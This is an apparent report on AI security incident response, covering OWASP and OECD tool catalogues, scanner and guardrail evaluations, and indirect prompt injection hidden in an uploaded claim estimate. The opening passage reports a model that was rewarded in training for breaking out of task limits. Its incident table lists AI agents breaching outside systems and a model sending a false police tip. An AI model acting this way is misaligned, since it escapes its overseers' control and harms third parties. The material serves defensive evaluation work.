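OpenAI also found cases in which a model had been rewarded during training for breaking out of a task's limits, and this kind of behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Neither CoSAI nor OWASP has a procedure for this problem. The agencies' later idea of "training-safe recovery" does address it, and the incident suggests that it fills a gap. OpenAI withdrew the model. In training its most capable models, it is making wider use of automated scoring that discourages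 unsafe behaviour and setting thresholds for when staff must intervene in a training run.

For the second restart, OpenAI says it reviews each type of work separately and requires restricted networks, monitoring and other safeguards. It did not automatically clear even its lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations. The technical report gives no date for resuming the paused training, and does not identify who would approve it or what tests the new controls had to pass, so outsiders can't compare this restart with the guidance in detail.

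### How long disclosure took in other cases

The TechRadar article by Mitiga's co-founder lists three slower cases from 2026. It attributes the Philadelphia figure to Anthropic but names no source for the other two, so those two are less certain than the Hugging Face dates.

| Case | Time | What the time measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face tells the public | 3 days | From the end of the attack to disclosure |
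| OpenAI tells Hugging Face | 9 days | From the first break-in to notification |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | From the tip to its discovery |
| OpenAI's agents breach an Australian system, apparently the Medicare portal | 84 days | From the breach to notification |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | About 4 months | From the breach to Google's confirmation |

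These figures measure different things, so they should not be ranked. The 84 days in the Australian case could mean that OpenAI took almost three months to notice the breach, or that it noticed early and was slow to tell anyone. TechRadar's article doesn't say when OpenAI discovered the breach, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it found the connection, so discovery took nearly all of the nine days. A contract requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would not have shortened the wait. The same clause would have allowed Anthropic to report the false tip on day 73. A customer that wants earlier warning also needs the developer to commit to monitoring its agents and to specify how quickly someone will review an alert.

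## How the OWASP and OECD tool catalogues are organised

OWASP maintains a catalogue of tools specifically for AI security. The OECD has a broader catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and volunteers keep lists of links on GitHub. A good catalogue lets a team choose its tools before an incident. Hugging Face had to find another language model in the middle of its incident because the commercial ones would not process its attack logs.

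### OWASP's landscape and who fills it

OWASP's catalogue, the AI Security Solutions Landscape, covers open-source and commercial products. OWASP publishes it as a document that it reissues periodically and as an online directory with filters. Each edition of the document is named after a quarter, but OWASP skips some quarters. The editions listed in OWASP's *AI Security Solution Landscape* jump from the third quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, so a tool launched in October 2025 would not have appeared in an edition for about six months or longer.

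The OWASP catalogue now has separate editions for language model applications and for agents. The applications edition matches products to the OWASP Top 10, a ranked list of the main risks in such applications, and the agents edition matches them to OWASP's guide to agent threats.

Anyone can propose an entry to OWASP's catalogue. In May 2026, OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape* described contributions as "open and reviewed for accuracy" and said the list was neither comprehensive nor an endorsement. In November, OWASP's *AI Security Landscape* repeated the disclaimer but no longer mentioned a review. Neither page explains what reviewers check.

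The entries seem to have been reviewed only lightly. Fiddler AI's entry includes a claim to "the industry's fastest guardrails", and Alice's includes a claim to the world's largest dataset of its kind. Varonis's product, Atlas, is listed under the title "AI Security Solution Landscape", the name of OWASP's own publication. In May, the directory misspelled Fickling, a tool for examining model files, as "Flickling". These slips are minor, but a reviewer who had opened the product pages would probably have caught the last two. It seems safest to treat each entry as the supplier's own description.

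Some suppliers also fund the project. F5 had a product in the directory in May, and OWASP (2026) announced the company as a sponsor in September. This is one more reason to take the disclaimer literally, though it isn't evidence of favouritism.

### What the filters sort by

In mid-November 2026, the directory offered these filters:

| Filter | Options and number of entries |
|---|---|
| Type of application | Generative AI and language models 145; agentic 84; red teaming 39 |
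| Licence | Commercial 238; open source 40 |
| Stage of work | Test and evaluate 110; monitor 93; operate 85; govern 71; deploy 59; develop and experiment 55; scope and plan 45; augment and fine-tune data 27; release 23 |
| Risk | The 2023 and 2025 Top 10 lists, a list for agents, and red teaming categories |

Only about one entry in seven is open source.

Red teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses, is an activity, so it is an odd category in a list of application types. Straiker's product, which attacks agents to test them, is listed under "agentic", while Dynamo AI's AgentWarden, which evaluates agents, is listed under "red teaming". A team that wants to test an agent has to check both categories.

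The totals also disagree, with the licence counts adding up to 278 and the application types to 268. Either at least ten entries have no application type, or some entries carry both licences. In the first case, users who filter by type first will miss those entries, so it is better to filter by licence first.

The stage counts add up to 568, or about two stages per entry, but some suppliers claim far more. In the May directory, Noma Security had eight of the nine stages and all ten risks, whereas Meta's Llama Guard had one stage and four risks. A supplier pays nothing for an extra label and appears in more searches with it. Some products are broad, but suppliers gain this visibility whether or not their claims are true. A tool with one or two labels may be easier to judge.

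The May entries for some open-source projects also showed two unlabelled numbers, probably GitHub stars (a kind of bookmark) and forks (copies made by other developers). Meta keeps Llama Guard and CyberSecEval, its set of security tests, in the same repository, so both had 2,600 stars. That number measures interest in the whole repository and can't help a reader choose between the two tools.

### No stage for incident response

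OWASP's nine stages follow the cycle in which developers plan, build, release and run software, and OWASP sorts security work by stage. None of the stages is for incident response, and a responder's tasks fit them unevenly. OWASP doesn't match those tasks to its stages, so the pairings below are only the most plausible ones.

| Responder's task | Nearest stage | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Notice an attack | Monitor | Well |
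| Disconnect a tool or isolate a session | Operate | Poorly; everyday filters and gateways fill this stage |
| Copy prompts, memory and the search index as evidence | None | Some monitoring products may keep part of it |
| Inspect a suspicious model file | Operate, or develop and experiment | Poorly; similar tools are in different stages |
| Repeat the attack after a repair | Test and evaluate | Well |
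| Restore the service in steps | Deploy or release | Partly; these stages concern new versions |

Two tools would help the bank that found extra code in a model file. Fickling takes apart pickle files, a format that some models use and that can contain runnable code. Dyana runs a suspicious file in an isolated environment and records what it does. In May, OWASP listed Fickling under the "develop and experiment" stage and Dyana under "operate", so a responder who looked under only one stage would have found one tool and had no reason to suspect the other existed.

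The May directory also had finer labels for what a product does, including "LLM Incident Detection and Response". Commercial products from Aim Security, Preamble and Straiker had this label, but no open-source entry did. The label combines detection with response, so a product that only raises alerts could qualify. Many entries had no labels of this kind.

Much containment work uses ordinary tools, and an AI catalogue like OWASP's shouldn't list every product that can cancel a password or copy a disk. But detaching an agent's memory or saving a vector database is specific to AI systems, and OWASP's own incident response guide includes such steps. Adding a "respond" label to existing entries would take little work and would show how few response tools there are.

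### One search, step by step

Suppose the insurer wants an open-source tool that detects prompt injection in its running claims assistant. In the May directory, the obvious choices were "open source", "operate" and LLM01, the Top 10's code for prompt injection. They gave three results:

- **Llama Guard** is a model that classifies prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, mainly by looking for harmful content such as violence. Meta makes a different model, Prompt Guard, to detect injected instructions.
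- **Insight For Webserver**, from Infotect Security, had no description in the directory. The name suggests protection for web servers, which may have nothing to do with the documents that an assistant retrieves.
- **Noma Security** is a company that sells a commercial platform. The directory labelled its entry as open source but showed no repository figures for it, so the insurer would have to ask whether there was any public code.

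Choosing "monitor" instead of "operate" left Noma as the only result. A tool that watches live traffic could belong to either stage, so the insurer would have to try both.

This search gives the insurer three results, and none of them may be suitable. If it drops the stage filter, it also gets scanners such as garak, which send test attacks to a model. These are useful before launch and after a repair, but they don't inspect real conversations.

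The directory also has no filter for which text a tool reads. LLM01 covers both direct and indirect injection. The insurer's attacker used indirect injection, hiding the instructions in an uploaded estimate, so a detector that reads only what garages type would have missed them. Before installing a tool, the insurer should find out whether it can check retrieved documents, then try it on estimate 4471 and a few hundred harmless estimates.

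The more useful entry was SpiceDB, an open-source database that records who may see what. The insurer could use it to limit each garage's searches to its own jobs, which was the fix its assistant needed most. SpiceDB carried the LLM01 code, but the directory listed it under the stages "scope and plan" and "develop and experiment", so a search for tools for systems already running left it out. A team gets more from the directory if it searches for the fault it needs to fix as well as the attack it wants to prevent.

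### The 2026 Top 10

The risk filters depend on the Top 10, which OWASP revises. OWASP (2026) dates the latest edition to 3 August 2026 and says it draws on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". ReversingLabs, citing Top 10 founder Steve Wilson, gives the number as 7,714. The project took the records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for the project's automatic classifiers to sort them.

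Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. Practitioners' votes are still the main basis for the ranking, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and they sometimes differ from the incident data. The gap is widest for prompt injection. It ranks first but would not have made the list on incident counts alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injections, so that few successful ones reach a public database.

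That is plausible but difficult to check, because nobody publishes a count of the attacks that defences stop. The wording of incident records may also play a part. Microsoft's October 2025 Copilot flaw is listed in the public record as command injection, and a classifier that read only that description could easily file it under another risk. How EchoLeak was counted would depend on whether the classifier categorised it by the attack's route or its effect.

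Misinformation, by contrast, ranks only seventh, although OWASP found it to be among the most common risks in the incident data. A company whose chatbot quotes prices or policies, as Air Canada's did, might reasonably look for tools against misinformation before tools against higher-ranked risks.

### What happens to the filters when the list changes

Each code in the Top 10 shows a risk's rank, so a risk that moves up or down gets a new code. The 2026 column follows the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

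| Code | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM04 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| LLM05 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
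| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure plugin design | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model theft | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

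Only prompt injection has had the same code in every edition, so the insurer's search would work with any of them. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, has had three codes. It is LLM03 in the 2026 list, but selecting LLM03 brings up tools for supply chains in the 2025 filter and tools against poisoned training data in the 2023 filter.

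The directory has lagged behind these changes. In May 2026 its entries still carried only 2023 codes, more than a year after the 2025 list came out. In November, three and a half months after publishing the 2026 list, OWASP offered filters for 2023 and 2025 but not for 2026.

Some labels may already be wrong. In May, Dyana was listed under LLM03 and LLM04, marked as 2023. In 2023 those codes meant training data poisoning and model denial of service, but Dyana inspects suspicious files, which has little to do with denial of service. The 2025 meanings, supply chain and poisoning, both fit. Whoever submitted the entry probably used the 2025 codes, and the directory attached the older year.

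OWASP can't fix this by converting the codes automatically. The category for vector and embedding weaknesses, which concern the lists of numbers that a RAG system searches, had no equivalent in 2023. IronCore Labs' Cloaked AI encrypts those lists, but in May its only code was the 2023 one for sensitive information disclosure. With each new edition, someone has to read the entries for nearly 280 products and decide where each belongs.

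Permanent identifiers that don't depend on rank would avoid most of the problem, and MITRE's ATLAS already uses them for attack techniques. Until OWASP adopts them too, a company that records risks in its own tool inventory should write the risk's name and the year of the list next to the code.

### The OECD catalogue

The OECD's Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI has a wider purpose than OWASP's directory. It covers tools meant to make AI fair, transparent, explainable and respectful of human rights, as well as secure. A lender whose model discriminates against a group of applicants is therefore more likely to find help there.

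The OECD catalogue defines "tool" broadly enough to include written documents. For example, its entry *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* is for the Top 10 list itself. The entry describes the list as "updated in 2025" and doesn't mention the 2026 edition.

The fields record the organisation that developed an entry, the type of approach, usage rights, target users, geographical scope, technology platforms and free-form tags. This suits a policy official who wants to know what kinds of tools exist and where they come from. But no field records the stage of work, so a responder who needs a tool to filter retrieved documents would have to rely on tags such as "llm" and "red-teaming".

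The OECD catalogue's descriptions can be as promotional as those in OWASP's directory. Its entry for *HiddenLayer AISec Platform* advertises "fast deployment and proactive responses to attacks" and lists many benefits without any test results.

Each entry also has a place for use cases, where users can describe their experience with the tool. This is the best idea in either catalogue, because a buyer would learn more from a hospital's account of how many false alarms a filter raised in its first month than from a list of features. However, the entries for the Top 10 and HiddenLayer's product have no use cases. Two entries are too few to judge the whole catalogue, but use cases are hard to collect because customers have little reason to review a security product publicly and may not want attackers to know which one they use.

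The OECD's disclaimer is more direct than OWASP's, stating that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". A supplier could still advertise a tool as "listed in the OECD catalogue", but buyers should not treat the listing as evidence of quality.

### Community lists

On GitHub, an "awesome list" is a page of links on one subject. Volunteers maintain the list, and others can propose additions. Two such lists on AI security have almost the same name. A group called AISecHub manages one, and a company called InnovGuard sponsors it (Ecosyste.ms, *Awesome AI Security*). The other dates from June 2023 and had 397 stars and 88 forks in January 2026 (Ecosyste.ms, *awesome-ai-security*).

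One advantage of these lists over both official catalogues is that GitHub keeps a public history of every change. Readers can see who added a tool and when, and sometimes the discussion about it. If a tool's developer added the link, readers can take that into account.

Readers can also check whether anyone still maintains a list. Ecosyste.ms, an index of such lists, shows that the 2023 list was last changed on 14 January 2026, but it last checked the list the next day, so the list's own page is a better place to see whether it is still active. Recent changes don't prove that a list's tools are up to date, since a maintainer can add new links every week without removing dead ones.

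The lists also refer to one another. The 2023 list appears in at least two others, including Awesome-AI-Security. Maintainers who read each other's pages will tend to pick up the same links, so finding a tool on three lists is weaker evidence than three separate recommendations. The 2023 list's permissive MIT licence covers only the text of the list. Each tool has its own terms, which may forbid commercial use.

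### The Open Secure AI Alliance's tools

The Open Secure AI Alliance has come closest to combining tools with guidance on incidents. It presented SAFE, its proposal for confidential incident reports, alongside a set of contributions from its members. As SiliconANGLE reported, these included:

- PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for automating test attacks on AI systems
- Cedar, Amazon's language for writing rules about who may do what
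- Agent Guard and Agent Watch from Palo Alto Networks
- asago, a Red Hat project that connects written policies to controls on running systems
- ADR, Uber's system for detecting and responding to threats involving agents

Converge Digest lists earlier contributions, such as Hugging Face's Safetensors, a format for model files. Unlike pickle files, Safetensors files can't contain runnable code, so a company that accepts only this format avoids the danger that Fickling checks for.

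The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* divides an agent system into seven layers that could also be used to organise a catalogue: the model; the agent and its context; the harness; policy, identity and governance; enforcement; containment and recovery; and a trusted foundation of hardware and keys. The containment layer covers isolating an agent, removing its access, stopping it and rolling back its actions. OWASP's directory has no such heading for responders to use.

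In early September, however, the alliance's website had no searchable list of tools and did not assign the contributions to the layers, so a responder would have to work out where each one belongs. Cedar clearly fits under policy, but ADR is harder to place because detection has no layer of its own and the name ADR covers both detection and response.

The selection is biased, since members contribute what they have already built and are willing to give away. A company may publish a tool because the tool is excellent, or because the company wants developers to get used to its paid products. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation described its role at the launch as providing a neutral environment for competitors. A neutral host would be a sensible choice to maintain a catalogue.

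SAFE could eventually supply the evidence missing from the OECD's empty use cases. The alliance plans to look for controls that fail repeatedly in members' incidents and to base its recommendations on those failures instead of on suppliers' advice. If ten reports described filters that never scanned retrieved documents, a catalogue could add a field showing whether each filter does so. This depends on companies being willing to report such failures.

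## How open-source AI security tools are reviewed and tested

Entries in the OWASP and OECD catalogues mostly repeat what suppliers say about their own products, but a separate OWASP project, the AI Exchange, rates tools. It began in 2022 and writes technical guidance that contributes to international standards on AI security. The ratings appear in *AI security testing*, its guide to testing AI systems by attacking them.

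### The AI Exchange's ratings

The AI Exchange separates tools for predictive models, which classify things or make forecasts, from tools for generative models, which produce text or images. The tools for predictive models are the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), Armory, Foolbox, TextAttack and the academic project DeepSec. The tools for generative models are PyRIT, garak, Prompt Fuzzer, Promptfoo and Guardrail, the AI Exchange's name for a filtering toolkit from the company Guardrails AI.

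Predictive models are easier to test than generative ones. A tool such as Foolbox alters an image slightly and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. If the classifier labels the original image a stop sign and the altered one a speed limit sign, the attack worked. A generative model produces free text, so a person or a program has to read the reply and decide whether the attack succeeded.

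The OWASP AI Exchange rates each tool on four criteria:

| Criterion | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | More than 3,000 GitHub stars | 1,000 to 3,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Community support | More than 100 contributors, who reply in under 3 days | 50 to 100 contributors, who reply in 3 to 14 days | Fewer than 50 contributors, who take over 14 days to reply |
| Scalability | Proven in large companies and with several AI frameworks | Can grow to some extent, with few frameworks | Suits small research projects |
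| Integration | Works with many other systems | Works with few systems or for one narrow purpose | Connects to little or nothing outside research |

The next table applies the first two criteria to the figures in the AI Exchange's own entries, which date from 2024.

| Tool | Stars | Popularity | Contributors | Response to reported problems | Community support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 4,900 | High | Over 100 | Within a week | High on contributors, Medium on speed |
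| Foolbox | 2,800 | Medium | Over 30 | A few weeks | Low |
| PyRIT | 2,000 | Medium | Over 125 | Within a week | High on contributors, Medium on speed |
| garak | 3,500 | High | Over 27 | Within a week | Low on contributors, Medium on speed |
| Prompt Fuzzer | 427 | Low | Over 10 | No fixes since July | Low |
| Promptfoo | 4,300 | High | Over 113 | A couple of days | High |

The community support criterion has two parts, and three of the six tools meet them at different levels. The scale has no rule for such cases, so the reviewers had to use their judgement, as they did for scalability and integration. Only the star and contributor counts are measurements, and they describe the project rather than how well the tool works. The AI Exchange states that it relied solely on public information such as code repositories and documentation, and none of its four criteria covers whether a tool finds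 attacks.

Some entries also contain mistakes. Armory's entry lists 26 contributors in one line and over 40 in another. PyRIT's entry lists text as the only data it handles, but also says it does object detection and speech recognition. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes PyRIT as working with audio, images and video.

The AI Exchange also marks which threats each tool covers. It marks only Promptfoo as covering indirect prompt injection, although garak now has a category of tests, called latent injection, that hide an instruction inside a longer text. The invented insurer, whose attacker hid instructions in an uploaded estimate, might rule out garak if it relied on the marks alone.

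The OWASP AI Exchange states that its assessments were accurate as of September 2024. Its current page has the same star counts for the predictive tools as an August 2025 copy, so nobody seems to have updated those figures since then.

### How a scanner works

*garak* (2024) introduced a scanner of the same name, which uses four types of component to send test attacks to a model and score its replies. Probes supply the attack prompts, and buffs modify them, for example by rewording. Generators connect the scanner to the model under test, called the target. Detectors check the replies to determine whether each attack succeeded.

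The scanner then calculates the attack success rate, which is the percentage of attempts that the judge marked as successful.

Tools differ mainly in how they produce attacks and judge replies. By late 2025, garak had 33 categories of probes, most with one to five probes each, according to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025). Many of its detectors just look for particular words or phrases, such as those that signal a refusal. PyRIT can run multi-turn conversations in which one language model writes the attacks and another judges the replies. Promptfoo runs tests that the user describes in a configuration file.

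Word matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can misclassify a reply. If a model answers "That would be dangerous, and here is why", a detector that looks only for "I can't help with that" will record a successful attack. A language model used as the detector would probably classify the reply as a refusal, but it takes more compute and its result may depend on how the user words its instructions.

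### Why an accurate judge can still produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a scanner sends 1,000 attack prompts to the insurer's assistant and 50 of them really succeed. The judge correctly labels 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures.

| | Judge reports success | Judge reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Attack failed | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

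The scanner reports 140 successful attacks, but 95 of them, about two thirds, are false alarms. It reports an attack success rate of 14% when the true rate is 5%.

The false alarms outnumber the real successes because far more attacks fail than succeed. If 500 of the attacks had succeeded, the same judge would have reported 450 true successes and 50 false ones, so only one finding in ten would have been wrong. A scanner's findings therefore become less reliable as the system it tests becomes more secure.

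This can mislead a team that uses a scanner to check a repair. If the insurer fixed its assistant completely, the judge would still report 100 successes out of 1,000. The team would see the count fall from 140 to 100 and might conclude the repair had mostly failed.

If the team knows how accurate the judge is, it can correct the overall rate. Let p be the true success rate, a the judge's accuracy and r the reported rate. Then:

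r = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a), so p = (r − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

With r = 0.14 and a = 0.9, p is 0.04 / 0.8, or 5%. The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate on successful and failed attacks. It also doesn't show which 45 of the 140 findings are real, so someone still has to read all 140.

### Tests of scanners

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) compared garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval. It found that all four had good collections of tests and active developers. At that time garak had just over 20 pairs of attacks and judging methods. The comparison helps explain how the designs differ, but the tools and the models they test have changed too much for it to be a guide to choosing a tool now.

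Erez, Hofman and colleagues examined the judge more closely in *When Scanners Lie* (2026). They work at Fujitsu's European research centre, and two of them also worked on the 2024 comparison. They ran 25 of the attack categories in garak version 0.13.2 against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They collected about 23,000 replies, using up to 100 prompts per category and three runs per model.

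They then scored the same replies with both garak's own judges and a language model, Grok 4.1. The two sets of scores differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six, where the reported success rate depended mostly on which judge was used.

To find out which was right, the researchers used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. Across the 22 disputed categories, garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok 89%. At 72% accuracy, the scanner in the invented example would report 302 successes, 266 (88%) of them false.

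Accuracy varied widely by category. In the "misleading" category, garak's judge was right only 2% of the time, but in four others it was more accurate than Grok. The best approach was therefore to replace only some of the judges. Replacing the first few raised accuracy to 81.9% for an extra $0.15 per scan, and replacing more raised it to 88.6% for $1.66. Replacing all of them cost $5.25, on top of about $15 for the scan itself.

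These accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2, which also makes mistakes. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. A second person might have labelled the ambiguous replies differently. The study also covers only one version of one scanner. Its percentages don't apply to PyRIT or Promptfoo, but any scanner with an automatic judge could have the same problem.

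A different kind of scanner inspects files before an agent uses them. *SkillSecurer* (2026) compared tools from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent that check agent skills, which are packages of instructions for particular tasks. The researchers planted injections in the skills and used GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether each scanner's findings matched them. This is a good method because a scanner gets no credit for flagging something harmless in the same file. The researchers also checked 64 cases by hand. But they had built a competing scanner, so an outside team should repeat the comparison.

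Promptfoo has likewise compared its own file scanner with a rival, ModelScan, on 11 files with documented vulnerabilities. It published the setup, so others can check the result. But with only 11 files, a tool that caught them all could still miss up to about 24% of similar files, at the 95% confidence level. The set had no clean files, so the comparison also couldn't measure false alarms.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, produced jointly with the AI Exchange, describes how PyRIT supports testing agents for poisoned memory and misused tools, and identifies gaps in automated agent testing. It is closer to a real evaluation than the star ratings are.

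### Tests of guardrails

A guardrail that detects prompt injection gives each text a score and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Comparing two detectors is therefore fair only if both have the same false-alarm rate, and researchers often use 1%.

Even a 1% false-positive rate may be too high for a busy system. If the insurer's assistant fetched 2,000 harmless documents a day, a detector with that rate would block about 20 of them daily, and there might be no real attack for months.

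*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents read. The harmless examples came from two simulated environments, AgentDojo (office, travel, banking and messaging tasks) and τ-bench (customer service tasks for a shop and an airline). Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without any attack, so every output was known to be harmless, and then replayed them with attacks planted in the data. A third set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and programming answers.

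In the table, the first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. The last three use the threshold at which the detector flags 1% of the harmless texts in that set.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
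| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it even flagged a message confirming that a user had changed a password.

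The share of tasks stopped is much higher than the share of outputs flagged because one false alarm can stop a whole task. AgentDojo's tasks have about 3.5 outputs each. If a detector flags 30.1% of outputs independently, it will stop about 71% of tasks (1 − 0.699^3.5), which is close to the 69.1% that Liu measured for ProtectAI v2.

Liu attributes PIGuard's results to its training data, which included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The test attacks were not among them but were similar and appeared in the same kinds of document. PIGuard's training data also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of those and 55.8% of the attacks that were not in its training data. Detection seems to depend on whether the developers trained the detector on the kind of text it will read. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on agents' documents and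 tool outputs, and its data contained none of the attacks in Liu's tests.

This undermines an earlier recommendation from Mozilla.ai, which tested nine open guardrails in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* in November 2025. As Liu reports, Mozilla.ai concluded from BIPIA's emails and tables that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. PIGuard may work well on emails like those in BIPIA, but a company shouldn't expect it to work as well for an agent that reads database records.

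False alarms were more predictable than detection, since a detector that flagged many harmless outputs in AgentDojo usually did so in τ-bench as well. Settings also had a large effect on false alarms. The detector Sheltron accepts a label describing where a text came from. It flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench outputs with a general label and 4.4% with the correct one. A company could easily reject a good tool because it had set the tool up badly.

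Liu's study is a single-author preprint. Liu used an AI assistant to write the code, run the experiments and draft the text, but the code is public. Both agent environments were simulated, and the attacks were fixed. An attacker who kept rewording an attack to get past a particular detector would probably succeed more often.

Other tests also show that results depend heavily on the examples used. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested the injection detector in LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, on a set that mixed attacks with harmless prompts containing suspicious wording. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the harmless prompts, the detector caught only 0.29% of the attacks, while flagging prompts at random at the same rate would have caught 5%.

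*Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 54.9% of 532 harmless examples and treats this as a serious concern for banks. But Semalith, the paper's own model, flagged 47.4% of the same examples. The examples came from BeaverTails, a general collection of questions and answers, so the result is weak evidence about banking customers.

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, write that developers who publish tests of their detectors often choose a different threshold for each set of examples or don't disclose the threshold's false alarm rate. Either practice can make a detector look better than it would be in use, where a company has to choose one threshold in advance. Goehausen and Sousa used a single threshold for all 16 of their test sets. They were testing their own company's detector, but their objections apply to any vendor.

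A filter's low false alarm rate can also be due to the model it checks. Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, found that filters on models' outputs rarely raised false alarms, largely because the models gave acceptable answers. When a model did produce something harmful, the filters sometimes missed it. Palo Alto Networks sells competing products, but any buyer still has reason to test a filter on harmful outputs as well as acceptable ones.

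### Popularity

GitHub stars accumulate over the years, and people seldom remove them when a project becomes inactive. Still, a popular tool has practical advantages. Other users are more likely to have found its faults, written instructions for it and connected it to common software, and someone is more likely to take over if the maintainers leave.

Popularity is poor evidence that a security tool works. Liu chose detectors mainly from the most downloaded ones on Hugging Face. One of them, JasperLS, flagged 99.9% of ordinary emails, web pages and software descriptions. Liu left out two more because they flagged every software description in the sample. Downloads can come from automated systems that fetch the same file every day, and from researchers who want a weak tool for comparison.

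A project's recent activity is more informative than its all-time totals. A buyer can look at when the last release came out, whether the maintainers fix reported security flaws, and how many people have made changes in the past six months. If one person made nearly all the changes, the project depends on that person.

### Licences and owners

| Tool | Licence in the AI Exchange's review | Developer or owner |
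|---|---|---|
| ART | MIT | IBM Research and a Linux Foundation project |
| Armory | MIT | Credited to MITRE, but the code is in Two Six Labs' account |
| Foolbox | MIT | Academic researchers |
| TextAttack | MIT | Academic researchers |
| PyRIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| garak | Apache 2.0 | NVIDIA |
| Prompt Fuzzer | MIT | Prompt Security, which SentinelOne bought in 2025 |
| Guardrail | Apache 2.0 | Guardrails AI |
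| Promptfoo | MIT, except for the attack-testing code | Promptfoo, which OpenAI agreed to buy in March 2026 |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences that allow commercial use and modification. When the AI Exchange reviewed Promptfoo, the main code was open source, but the folder with the attack-testing features had a proprietary licence. A security team would want the tool for these features, so a company should check the licence terms for every part of the version it plans to install. Six of the models on Liu's list, including Meta's Prompt Guard, required users to accept a licence agreement before downloading them.

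The AI Exchange's reviews give no version numbers, and some of the tools have changed owners since it wrote them. It credits Promptfoo to a community, for example, although a company develops it. Protect AI, which made LLM Guard, ModelScan and three of the detectors that did badly in Liu's tests, became part of Palo Alto Networks in 2025. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, now belongs to Check Point, according to AppSec Santa. garak moved from an individual developer's account to a large company's, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* now names NVIDIA as its developer.

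A company that buys an open-source project can give it more staff and money. It may also stop supporting the free version, change the licence for later releases, or direct development towards its own products. Users can normally keep the version they have under its original licence, but someone has to maintain it, because a scanner soon becomes much less useful if its attacks are not updated.

Ownership also matters when someone uses a tool to compare suppliers, because OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA all sell models or the hardware and services that run them. There is no evidence that any of them has adjusted a scanner to favour its own products, and anyone can inspect open code. But a company choosing between OpenAI's model and a competitor's would be wise to use a second scanner, or at least to read a sample of the models' replies itself.

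### Testing a listed tool on one's own system

Suppose the insurer has shortlisted a scanner and two filters. It can test them in six steps.

1. **Check the basics.** Someone confirms the licence, the owner and the date of the last release, and whether the filter can read retrieved documents as well as typed questions.
2. **Test what needs no judge.** The AI Exchange recommends testing access to documents separately from the model. One garage searches for its own job, to confirm that the search works, and a second garage then runs the same search. The test fails if any part of the first garage's file comes back, whatever the assistant would have said about it. This checks the insurer's new search restriction and requires almost no labelling.
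3. **Screen the filters on ordinary documents.** Twenty harmless estimates are enough to expose a filter that flags 30% of them, since it should flag about six. Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail* describes free software that runs different filters through the same few lines of code.
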